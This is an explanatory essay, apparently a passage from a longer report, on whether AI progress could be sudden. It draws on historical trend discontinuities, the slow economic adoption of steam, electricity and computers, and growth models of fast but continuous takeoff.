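| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. Some of the twelve overlap. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three, because AI Impacts measured the tallest structures in several ways, and the Great Eastern accounts for two. Nine of the 21 areas that the trends cover had such a jump.

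These percentages probably overstate how often technology in general jumps, because the researchers picked cases that looked abrupt. AI Impacts describes its rates as a loose upper bound. The researchers may have missed some jumps in trends they followed only briefly, but that probably affected the percentages much less than selecting for abruptness did.

Even in this selected group, most progress came in ordinary steps. Large, robust jumps made up an average of 14% of a trend's total progress, or 38% in the trends that had such jumps. They accounted for about 1.4% of new data points. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

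Most of the jumps came after 1800, perhaps because better records survive from that period. They have not obviously become more frequent since. Of the nine events since 1900 that produced a robust jump of more than ten years, seven happened by 1960.

### Nuclear weapons and the telegraph

The size of the nuclear jump does not depend much on how one draws the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts it at more than 3,000 years with either a straight line or an exponential curve that leaves out early gunpowder. AI Impacts thinks the main cause was a natural gap between chemical and nuclear energy, though many people attribute the jump to the chain reaction, which starts only once there is enough material in one place. Materials store about a hundred thousand times as much nuclear energy as chemical energy by weight, according to Grace (2015),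 *What's up with nuclear weapons?*. Nothing falls in the thousandfold range between the most energetic chemicals and the least energetic nuclear materials, so once people could release nuclear energy, they had no intermediate explosives to build.

The cost of an explosion shows no such leap. AI Impacts compared the cost of releasing as much energy as a ton of TNT, in roughly 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost |
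|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| First nine atomic bombs, cost of each extra bomb | $16,800 |
| First nine atomic bombs, including research and factories | $111,000 |
| American weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

These estimates are rough. For example, the figures for ordinary explosives exclude the rest of the bomb, and the figure for extra atomic bombs relies on an anecdote about what a single bomb cost. If the estimates are approximately right, nuclear explosives were at first no cheaper than TNT and became much cheaper sometime in the following decades. On these estimates, the atomic bomb brought no jump in destruction per dollar in 1945, although it certainly brought one in the destruction a single aircraft could deliver.

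The date of the telegraph's jump also depends on the measure used. The first Atlantic cable worked for only about six weeks in 1858. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), an engineer raised the voltage to strengthen its weak signal and destroyed the insulation after 400 messages. A second cable made a lasting connection in 1866, and it was so much faster that it counted as another enormous jump, although the first had already raised the record. Measured by record speed, the revolution therefore came in 1858, eight years before merchants could rely on a transatlantic telegraph.

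The measure was also narrow. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* timed a 140-character message, a length it calls somewhat arbitrary. Requiring the message to cross an ocean excluded older systems such as the semaphore, which passed signals between towers within sight of each other. The researchers expected this to make a jump more likely.

A broader measure gives the opposite result. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplied the amount of information a system could carry by the distance it could carry it, and found no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015. AI Impacts later noted uncorrected errors on the page, but thinks they probably don't affect this conclusion.

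### Smooth trends that cross a threshold

The first non-stop transatlantic flight was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, but aeroplanes had reached that speed gradually. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could already reach about 30 miles per hour, an average speed that liners achieved only around 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes did not have that range until 1919, so the first crossing added sixteen years of improvement in their speed to the transatlantic record all at once.

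The intercontinental missile was similar. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to start out fast to travel far. Grace calculates that crossing the Atlantic requires a speed of about 7,000 knots, which was hundreds of years ahead of the trend for aircraft. Any ballistic missile that could cross the ocean in the 1950s was therefore certain to break the speed record by a huge margin.

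Anyone following rockets could have predicted this, because rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds and the required speed was known from physics. People who followed only the record for crossing the Atlantic had no such warning. A jump on one measure therefore need not surprise people who are watching the technology that is about to take over.

### Famous inventions without a clear jump

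Records of book production are too poor to show whether the printing press, many people's first example of a sudden breakthrough, was one. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* used estimates of how many books Western Europe produced in each century and, for later periods, each half-century. The figure for 1500, the first after Gutenberg, was 180 years ahead of trend. But the figures for 900 and 1200, long before Europe had the press, were 161 and 134 years ahead, so a jump of 180 years is not remarkable in data this sparse and noisy.

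English book prices fell sharply after printing arrived, but the price series has only 32 quotations from before 1450, and it shows a similar fall around 1350, possibly because paper was replacing parchment. Printing greatly improved copying. One estimate is that the cost per book fell about 340-fold, and another is that productivity rose 20-fold over two centuries. AI Impacts wanted to test a measure of this kind, such as pages produced per worker per hour, but found no data from before the press.

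Missing data can also create apparent jumps. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, while two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 appear to have been more than a thousand years ahead. Those two jumps may exist only because nobody recorded the smaller improvements that came before them.

AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* reports that American deaths from syphilis fell quickly in the 1940s, but never by as much as ten years' progress at once. The largest departure from the trend was five years' progress around 1940, two years before the United States had enough home-produced penicillin to treat ten people. A national campaign against syphilis that began in 1938 may have contributed.

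Among syphilis patients who finished their treatment, penicillin cured about 85%, while the older treatment, with arsenic and bismuth, reportedly cured more than 90%. But the older treatment took about a year and could be dangerous, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough of it. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could complete the course. On these figures, the share of all patients who were cured would have risen from less than a quarter to about 85%. AI Impacts doubts that this very large gain was far ahead of trend. As recently as 1910, the new drug Salvarsan had replaced mercury, which often poisoned patients and may not have helped them at all.

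AI Impacts also looked at two trends in AI. *Historic trends in chess AI* shows that the rating of the best chess program rose steadily from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress at the previous rate, partly because the test computers were faster. The ratings show no ten-year jump around 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue was not on the list, which compares programs on standard hardware. Still, ordinary chess programs improved steadily while machines went from losing to the best human players to beating them.

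The other AI case was a competition in labelling photographs. In 2010 and 2011, every team got at least 25% of the images wrong, but in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet got only 16.4% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that this jump equalled three years of progress at the earlier rate if progress is measured by the error rate, four if by its logarithm, and six if by its inverse. Two earlier competitions were too few to show which of these trends was right.

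### Is a year the right unit?

AlexNet set off a boom in neural networks but did not come close to the survey's ten-year threshold. One reason is that jumps measured in years are much harder to achieve in fields that are already moving fast. A result ten years ahead of the trend is only 7% above it if the quantity doubles every century, but about a thousand times above it if the quantity doubles every year.

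Measuring jumps in years ahead of trend weakens any comparison between old technologies and AI. In a 2020 discussion of the surveys, one participant considered a secret AI project with ten thousand times the budget of the largest known ones. At the rate computing for AI was then growing, the project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of trend. AI Impacts would not have counted that as a jump, although it could have given the project's owner an enormous lead.

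Measuring jumps in years is still useful to anyone planning around the trend, because it shows how much earlier something arrives than people would have expected. But for a technology that might transform the economy within a few years, a jump of three or four years could use up most of the warning time, so a threshold of ten years is too high.

### When the rate of progress changes

Like the airspeed record, several other trends moved to a much faster pace:

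| Measure | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest superconducting temperature | 0.41 degrees a year | 5.7 degrees a year |
| Land speed record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
| Books produced in Western Europe | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years |
| Brightest artificial light | About 0.5% a year | About 90% a year |

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. For decades, physicists found materials that worked at slightly higher temperatures, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit. The next year a related ceramic, YBCO, worked at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero, and by 1988 the record was about 125. The 1986 discovery was itself only 26 years ahead of trend,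 but it led researchers to a new family of materials where progress was much faster.

The pace of land speed records increased even more sharply, shortly after the first jet-propelled car. Records had been rising by 18 miles per hour every ten years, and at the new rate the same gain took about forty days. But no car was ever more than ten years ahead of a single straight line drawn through the whole record. Jumps of up to 25 years appear only if the record is split into several shorter trends.

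Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change of pace, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. If the connection is real, more fast progress is likely to follow a jump. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that somebody should check. Sparse records may explain part of it, because they can make a change of pace look like a jump.

### Sempere's fifty technologies

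Technologies that were not chosen for being abrupt give a fairer estimate of how often progress jumps. Nuño Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, took fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, ranging from aviation and radar to condoms and portable gas stoves. Mostly from reading the Wikipedia article on each one, he judged that 19 had jumped at some point, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not.

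He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies in the sample. They included aviation, nuclear weapons, printing, radar, aluminium production and PCR, the standard method of copying DNA in a laboratory. He guessed that about a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for a large, robust jump, which would be four technologies, or 8% of the sample.

A small overlap between the two surveys allows a rough check of Sempere's guess. AI Impacts had already investigated seven of the 12 technologies where Sempere saw a big jump, and had found a large, robust jump in three of them. If the same proportion held for all 12, about five technologies in fifty would have such a jump. That is close to Sempere's guess, though seven cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

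Sempere's method avoids the worst of the selection problem but relies more on one person's impressions. He acknowledged that his interest in jumps might have led him to see too many. He also often did not name a measure, and when critics chose one, some of his big jumps seemed to disappear. One was the type of transistor now used in computer chips, which appeared in 1959. Early versions were slower and less reliable than existing transistors, and the amount of computing a dollar could buy kept growing at almost the same rate. Petroleum use rose suddenly in the nineteenth century, but a better product can quickly displace a worse one without a sudden improvement in what people can do, such as heat their homes.

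Another critic objected to the whole exercise, arguing that almost any development looks continuous with enough archives and hindsight. In his view, a better test is whether the effects were sudden for other people who had to make decisions. For example, Western shipbuilders made larger ships step by step, but the change was sudden for Japanese officials who had not seen the steps. Sempere replied that he had counted many inventions with earlier versions as jumps, including radar, which went through several models during the Second World War.

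### What makes a jump more likely

New physical principles are the most obvious cause of jumps, and they seem to cause some of the largest. Nuclear weapons used a kind of energy that no earlier explosive had used, and YBCO belonged to a new class of superconductor. But new principles don't seem to make jumps common, since most trends in basic physics were fairly smooth. The energy of particle accelerators, for example, depends on advanced physics but never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress.

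Jumps also seem more likely on measures that few people have been trying to improve. When many skilled people work on something, they should find most of the easy improvements early, leaving fewer large ones to find all at once. The Paris Gun, for example, could send a shell about 25 miles up, but its designers wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and the altitude was a side effect. Perhaps armies could have built such a gun earlier but had no reason to. Copying books is another possible example. One critic of Sempere's review estimated that producing manuscripts before the press took the equivalent of about 25,000 full-time workers, and presumed that far less effort went into finding a better method.

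The survey's averages fit this explanation. Product trends that measured a single feature, such as size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while those that measured something closer to the product's main purpose averaged 0.3. However, about half or more of the jumps in features came from ships and tall structures, so this comparison rests on fewer independent cases than it seems to. AI Impacts did not measure effort directly, and Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question.

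Some projects also deliver nothing until they are complete. An Atlantic cable that is two-thirds finished is useless, and so is a partly built bridge. Progress on such projects has to come in large steps, and one determined backer can make a difference. The American businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay the cable, and Grace suspects that he brought it forward by years. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

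Jumps were also more common where the shape of the earlier trend was unclear. All ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others had jumps, compared with about half of the twenty that kept a consistent shape. Some of the jumps may therefore reflect a poor choice of trend more than a sudden advance.

### What the base rate suggests about AI

Sempere used his results to estimate that a typical technology has about a 10% chance of ever making a large, robust jump, and that one which does jump has about a 1% chance of doing so in any given year. Taken at face value, these figures give about a 1% chance of a jump in any particular decade. For AI he raised them to 30% and 2%, which gives about 5% for a decade. He based this adjustment on his experience as a forecaster and said he had no principled way of making it.

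These rates cover a technology's entire history, but the dispute about takeoff is mainly about the period around when AI matches human abilities. A jump in that period is less likely than a jump at some point in the technology's history. Many people have also worked on AI for years, which should make large overlooked improvements rarer. For reasons like these, one of Sempere's critics thought a 24% chance of a big jump at some point was compatible with a 5% chance of one near human-level AI.

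There are also reasons for a higher estimate. A jump in any important ability, such as programming, persuasion or scientific research, could matter. If ten abilities each had an independent 10% chance of a jump, the probability of at least one jump would be 65%. The true figure would probably be lower, because the same methods improve many AI abilities together. AI could also resemble the transatlantic aeroplane, improving steadily in several respects but having little effect on some kinds of work until it becomes reliable enough.

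Neither of the two AI trends in the survey had a jump of more than ten years, but two cases are weak evidence, and both trends ended before the recent growth of large language models. Measurements of AI itself should count for more than a base rate drawn from pyramids, bridges and guns. The historical surveys are more useful as a warning against ruling out a large jump or expecting one by default, since such jumps have happened repeatedly but were uncommon even among cases chosen for being abrupt.

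## Records of adoption: how long steam, electricity and computers took to change economies

A new engine or computer changes an economy only once it is widely used, which has usually taken decades. Steam, for example, added most to British productivity growth in the 1850s and 1860s, more than eighty years after Watt's patent. Some researchers conclude that AI will also change economies slowly, however fast it improves. Others reply that AI, unlike steam engines, could do much of the work of putting itself to use.

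Adoption is the spread of a technology among users, and it happens while the technology is still improving. A mill owner in 1800 who kept his waterwheel might have been slow to see the value of steam, or he might have been right that water was still cheaper. A long delay between an invention and its economic effects therefore doesn't by itself show that users were slow to see its value.

### The S-shaped curve

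Economists often measure adoption as the share of potential users who have taken up a technology. The share usually rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer non-users remain, so its graph looks like a stretched S. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, trace this approach to Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 studied how hybrid corn seed spread across American farmland. The usual formula is:

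share at time t = M / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

M is the final share, t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half of M, and r sets how fast adoption spreads. If everyone eventually adopts and r is 0.22 a year, the share takes about 11 years to go from 1% to 10% and another 20 to reach 90%. Half of all users join within the middle ten years. The curve has no jumps, but a supplier of the older technology might well experience those ten years as a collapse.

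Early growth on an S-shaped adoption curve looks exponential whatever the final share will be, so a fast start is weak evidence of how widely the technology will eventually be adopted.

Economists explain the shape of the adoption curve in several ways. Users may differ, so that a large firm profits from an expensive machine years before a small one does, and more firms adopt it as the price falls. Or people may wait until they have seen others succeed, so knowledge spreads somewhat like an infection. A price cut should speed up adoption a lot in the first case and less in the second.

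The share of users also leaves out how much each one uses the technology, so a company with one computer counts the same as a company with one on every desk. Fink and colleagues note that national curves are typically no longer S-shaped once researchers account for intensity of use.

### Steam engines

Britain's steam power grew for a century and a half without any obvious surge. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, gives these figures, from which the shares follow:

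| Year | Steam horsepower | Steam's share of steam, water and wind power |
|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 6% |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 21% |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 46% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 90% |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 98% |

Measured by its share of Britain's power, steam was about halfway through its spread in 1830. Total demand for power was also growing, so Britain had sixty times as much steam power in 1907 as in 1830. Steam horsepower doubled every 11 to 17 years between the dates in the table, but it started from so little that steam engines still made up only about 1.5% of the country's capital in 1830.

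Crafts estimated how much this added to the growth of output per worker. He counted the extra engine power per worker, weighted by the share of national income that engines earned, and then added the savings from cheaper power. For example, a year's use of one horsepower cost £7.9 in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, in constant prices. Multiplied by the 9.66 million horsepower in use, that is a saving of about £38 million, or 1.8% of national output, which comes to roughly 0.05% a year over forty years. He made similar estimates for railways, which at first depended entirely on steam. The totals are:

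| Period | Steam's contribution to growth in output per worker |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 percentage points a year |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

Railways accounted for about two-thirds of the peak contribution. The estimates leave out indirect effects, such as factories clustering in cities once they no longer needed a river. Crafts thinks these effects were negligible before 1850 and probably larger afterwards, so including them would make steam's impact appear even later.

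Much of the delay came from the engines themselves. The Newcomen engines that preceded Watt's burned about fifteen times as much coal per unit of power as the best engines of the early twentieth century. High-pressure steam saved a great deal of coal, but textile mills could not use it economically until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s. Steam power in a typical Lancashire mill cost as much in 1830 as in 1800, so many mill owners who stayed with water power were making a sensible choice.

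Crafts puts the lag after Watt's engine at about eighty years and attributes it to the time people needed to understand what steam could do, when science was still fairly primitive. That part of the delay should shrink if a technology improves much faster than steam did. Steam is therefore weaker evidence that organisations are slow to change.

### Factories built around electricity

Electricity is a better example of slow reorganisation. According to History News Network, light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* cites figures from a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David showing that almost twenty years later, at the turn of the century, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories.

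A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Builders stacked the floors around the engine to keep the shafts short, and the belts all ran at the same speed. An owner who replaced the engine with one big electric motor but changed nothing else gained little.

The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) places the change from shafts and belts to individual motors between 1880 and 1930. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around a shaft. The new system used less energy, but Devine considers the increase in output from the same equipment and labour more important.

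In American manufacturing, productivity growth sped up markedly only after the First World War. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, connect this to a new kind of factory designed around electric power. They call the change a discontinuity, though it was in the growth rate rather than the level of output. Slow adoption can therefore have effects that are not gradual: electric motors spread over several decades, but productivity growth accelerated fairly late and fairly quickly.

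### Computers and the missing productivity

In 1987 the American economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (1989), in *Computer And Dynamo*, responded by comparing computers with electricity. Business results in 1900 showed little sign of an electrical revolution, and David advised economists to judge computers over a similarly long period.

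The gain arrived in the second half of the 1990s. Crafts reproduces estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel for American businesses outside farming, which divide up as follows:

| Growth in labour productivity, % a year | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From computers, software and telecoms equipment | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
| From everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Total | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

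The contribution of everything else barely changed, so computing equipment accounts for the whole acceleration. The estimates also make Solow's paradox less strange. Computers already provided half of all productivity growth before 1990, and their contribution in those years was larger than steam's ever was in Britain. Part of that difference arises because American statisticians allow generously for improvements in computer quality. Crafts roughly estimates that this adds a little under 0.2 percentage points a year, which would still leave computers ahead. He suggests that the real puzzle may be why people expected so much from computers so soon.

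Some of the later gain came from making computers rather than using them, so it could come before millions of offices had reorganised. In 1996–2001, rising productivity in the industry that made the equipment contributed 0.77 of the 1.79 points. That industry produced only 2.5% of business output, so its own productivity must have risen by about 30% a year.

Some economists have doubted that electrification and computing have much in common. David later presented more evidence for the comparison. But two examples can't show how long such changes normally take, especially when he chose one because it resembled the other.

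### Have the delays become shorter?

The apparent shortening of delays across the three cases depends on the starting dates. Crafts counts about 80 years for steam and about 40 for electricity. For computers, the delay was around 45 years from the first commercial machines in the early 1950s, or 25 from the first microprocessor in 1971. Counting from Newcomen's engine of 1712 would make the delay for steam closer to 140 years.

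The economist Diego Comin and his co-authors have gathered much larger samples, but they measure adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a particular country. They estimate it by comparing countries' curves for the same technology, such as telephone lines relative to the size of the economy. A late arrival moves a country's curve sideways, and less intensive use moves it down. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) found an average lag of 47 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) found an average of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Even after leaving out the extremes, the longest lags in that study were about ten times the shortest.

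These lags have fallen a lot. Fink and colleagues applied the same method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and found an average lag of 50 years for those invented before 1950 and 15 years for those invented after 2000. The true fall may be smaller, because the average for recent technologies may leave out the slowest countries. If a country will take 40 years to adopt a technology invented in 2005, its lag can't be measured yet.

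Comin and Mestieri found that poorer countries now get new technologies sooner than they used to, but that the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they use each one has widened. On average, non-Western countries used a technology about half as intensively as Western ones. Average income in the West was 1.9 times that elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri estimate that differences in adoption account for about three-quarters of that increase, with late arrival mattering most in the nineteenth century and low intensity of use in the twentieth. Fink and colleagues see signs that the gap in intensity is closing for technologies introduced after 2000.

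Economic effects can therefore take a long time even when the arrival lag is short. Companies can release an AI product in most countries on the same day, which cuts the arrival lag almost to nothing, but people still have to find uses for it and change how they work.

### AI as "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this history to argue that AI will transform economies over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, deciding to use them, and making the wider changes in firms, laws and habits that let use spread. They think each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods need not produce a sudden change in the economy.

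Their strongest examples come from work where mistakes can do serious harm. They compiled about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who would commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still used decades-old statistical techniques. One reason for this caution is that complex models can fail in ways that tests miss. The health software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in the tests but didn't help with new patients.

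Elsewhere, they expect the limits to come from how people and organisations learn. Much of a firm's knowledge is not written down, so an AI system cannot simply read it, and privacy rules prevent firms from pooling what they learn. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers needed more driving on real roads for each round of improvement, and could expand it only as far as safety allowed.

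Kapoor and Narayanan think the argument holds however quickly AI methods improve. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design.

Electricity supports this argument well, because good motors existed for decades before most factories benefited from them. Steam supports it less, because much of the delay came from poor engines. The fifty prediction systems are good evidence about cautious institutions, but they are narrow tools. A hospital's reasons for distrusting one may not apply to an AI system that drafts software for a shop.

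The two have since adjusted their position. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, described advanced AI as transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace, but they now put more weight on altering the bottlenecks that hold back the whole process. For instance, if AI discovers drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, they want to know whether regulators could make trials faster. This is sensible, but it makes past delays a less reliable guide, because future delays would then depend on what governments and firms decide to do.

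### How far AI has spread

People have started using AI quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers had reached only 20% within three years, but a computer was a large purchase, whereas anyone with a web browser could try a chatbot. Most people also used AI rarely, and it assisted with just 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

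More than a billion people now use AI. The latest American figures still show a large gap between trying it and relying on it:

- A quarter of businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. In computing and publishing, the share is above 60%.
- In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily, as Gallup (2026) found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*.

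The financial effects are smaller still. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, no higher a share than before. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had so far raised American output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. The sums invested are far larger, but most of the money pays for imports. These gains come from construction and higher share prices rather than from using AI, and Furman calls the signs of higher productivity from its use "debatable and not large".

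So far, AI adoption looks much like the early years of electricity or computers, except that first use has spread faster. AI improved enormously while the share of companies seeing any effect on profit did not change, which is evidence against the idea that better AI automatically and immediately raises output. It is much weaker evidence about the next few years, since steam also contributed almost nothing to growth for sixty years while its horsepower doubled repeatedly.

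The measures can also miss growth in AI's impact. McKinsey's 37% is the share of companies where AI has had any effect on profit, so it would stay the same if the effect doubled at every one of them. Employee surveys record who uses AI and may miss work that AI agents do with little human involvement. If agents take over whole tasks, the share of workers using AI could level off while AI does more and more work, much as steam's share of power levelled off near 100% while its horsepower kept rising.

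### If AI does the work of adoption

Many forecasters doubt that AI will follow these precedents. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a common view among AI safety researchers that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after it arrived, even though electricity and the internet took decades to do so.

One argument for this view is that AI could do the work of adoption that people did slowly in the past. Factory managers had to work out new layouts by trial and error, and each industry had to learn largely for itself. A capable AI system could plan a reorganisation, write the software, train the staff and pass on what worked to thousands of other firms. An AI that could do an entire job would also require less reorganisation, because a manager could assign it work as they would a new employee. New companies could start with AI and would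 have nothing to reorganise.

How much time this saves depends on how long the other steps take. Suppose a change would normally take 40 years, with 30 for learning and redesign and 10 for construction, testing and legal approval. If AI did the first part ten times as fast, the whole change would take 13 years. Even if AI did it instantly, the change would take 10 years unless someone also sped up the rest. Both are much faster than 40 years, so a forecast of "decades, as before" is hard to defend for AI that can do most office work. AI that needs constant checking would save much less time.

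An attacker can use AI to cause damage without waiting for organisations to adopt it, as a follow-up published in May 2026 on Kapoor and Narayanan's website accepts. So even if records of adoption are useful for predicting how soon AI will raise output, they are a poor guide to how soon it could become dangerous.

A second argument is that the most important changes may happen inside a few laboratories. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Kapoor and Narayanan's account, in which progress depends on constant feedback from real users, with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, only AI companies need to adopt it at first, and they have the skills and a strong incentive to do so.

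In the 1990s, the computer industry's productivity rose by around 30% a year while most other businesses changed slowly. Because the industry was so small, this added less than one percentage point a year to national productivity growth. This is a partial precedent for how a laboratory could make very fast progress that barely affected total output until its systems came into wider use.

The argument also depends on AI being able to do the research. Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents write research papers on AI, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. Kapoor and colleagues think AI is much better at tasks with easily checked answers than at open-ended ones, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

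## Mathematical models: how continuous progress can be fast

Progress can be continuous and still leave people very little time, because continuity limits the size of each step but not the number of steps in a year. Suppose a technology improves in steps of 1%, so it needs about 70 steps to double. Doubling takes 70 years at one step a year, but only ten weeks at one step a day, though progress is just as smooth. At the daily rate, the technology is about 38 times as good after a year.

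Gradual progress in AI may leave time to adapt, but how much time depends on how fast AI improves. People often infer that there is time simply because the change is gradual. In an article from MIT Sloan, for example, a researcher who studied AI's success at workplace tasks argues, "Because the change is gradual, there is a window to adapt." Economists and forecasters have modelled several ways in which small steps could come very quickly, and critics mostly disagree with them about what would slow those steps down.

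### Growth that speeds itself up

With B = 0.55, Roodman's estimate from the historical record, each doubling of output takes about 68% as long as the one before. Suppose that world output has already sped up enough to double in four years, which means growth of about 16% in the first year. If it stays on the curve, the next doublings go like this:

| Doubling | Years it takes | Years since the start | Output |
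|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Second | 2.7 | 6.7 | 4 |
| Third | 1.9 | 8.6 | 8 |
| Fourth | 1.3 | 9.9 | 16 |
| Fifth | 0.9 | 10.7 | 32 |

The first twelve-month doubling of output ends about ten and a half years after the start. By then output has risen 25-fold, compared with sixfold if it had kept doubling every four years. The curve has no jumps, but the formula reaches infinity after 12.6 years, so it must fail before then.

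This path counts as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test because its four-year doubling ends in year 4, before its first one-year doubling begins in the middle of year 10. On this curve, a doubling always takes 1 − 2^(−0.55), or about 32%, of the time left before the formula reaches infinity. The four-year doubling therefore ends 8.6 years before that point and the one-year doubling starts 3.2 years before it, so the path passes the test whether that point is in 2045 or 2145.

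The value of B has a large effect on the warning time. On any such curve:

years left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

If growth reached 6% a year, the formula would give about 30 years with B = 0.55, 17 with B = 1 and 8 with B = 2.

AI workers could restore the weakened feedback from output to ideas, because a growing economy could build more of them. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that standard models of research and growth generally produce explosive growth if reinvesting output can increase the supply of labour. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines can produce twice as much using existing ideas. The extra researchers among them also find new ideas, so output more than doubles, which pays for still more workers.

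Growth could become very fast even without new ideas. Suppose an economy invests 30% of its output in AI workers and the equipment they need, and each dollar invested adds a dollar to annual output. Ignoring wear and tear, the economy grows by 30% a year and doubles in about 2.6 years. This is ordinary exponential growth, but at a rate no large economy has sustained.

One objection is that the equipment may be slow to build. If each dollar produced only 20 cents a year, the same investment would give 6% growth. Astral Codex Ten compares the problem to taking the plans for a stealth bomber to ancient Rome. Even with willing helpers, the traveller would first have to learn to produce coal, oil, steel, aluminium, plastics and microchips, which would take centuries. Optimists answer that a very capable AI would find shortcuts, such as robots that build factories. Nobody can list those shortcuts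 in advance, so the disagreement is hard to settle by argument. The key question is how quickly AI and physical equipment together can produce more of themselves.

### A small sector that grows quickly

Total growth can also accelerate when no part of the economy does. Suppose 1% of an economy doubles every year while the rest grows by 3%:

| Year | Growth of total output | Fast sector's share at the end of the year |
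|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 4% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 7% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 13% |
| 5 | 15% | 22% |
| 6 | 24% | 35% |
| 7 | 37% | 51% |

Each sector grows at a constant rate. Total growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by each sector's size, so it rises as the fast sector's share of output increases. The fast sector starts the seventh year with 35% of output, so total growth that year is 0.35 × 100% + 0.65 × 3%, or about 37%.

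Somebody who watched only total growth could mistake the 4–5% of the first two years for an ordinary recovery, even though the fast sector was doubling from the beginning. If the sector started smaller, the change would take longer to show in total growth. Starting from 0.01% of the economy, the sector would need between six and seven years to reach 1%, and total growth would stay below 4% throughout.

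The table assumes that the fast sector's products keep their price, which is often false. If the quantity doubles and the price halves every year, buyers spend the same amount, so the sector stays at about 1% of the economy and total growth stays near 4% indefinitely. If the price falls by 30% a year, growth in the seventh year is about 9% instead of 37%. Computer makers in the 1990s remained a small part of the economy despite their rapid gains.

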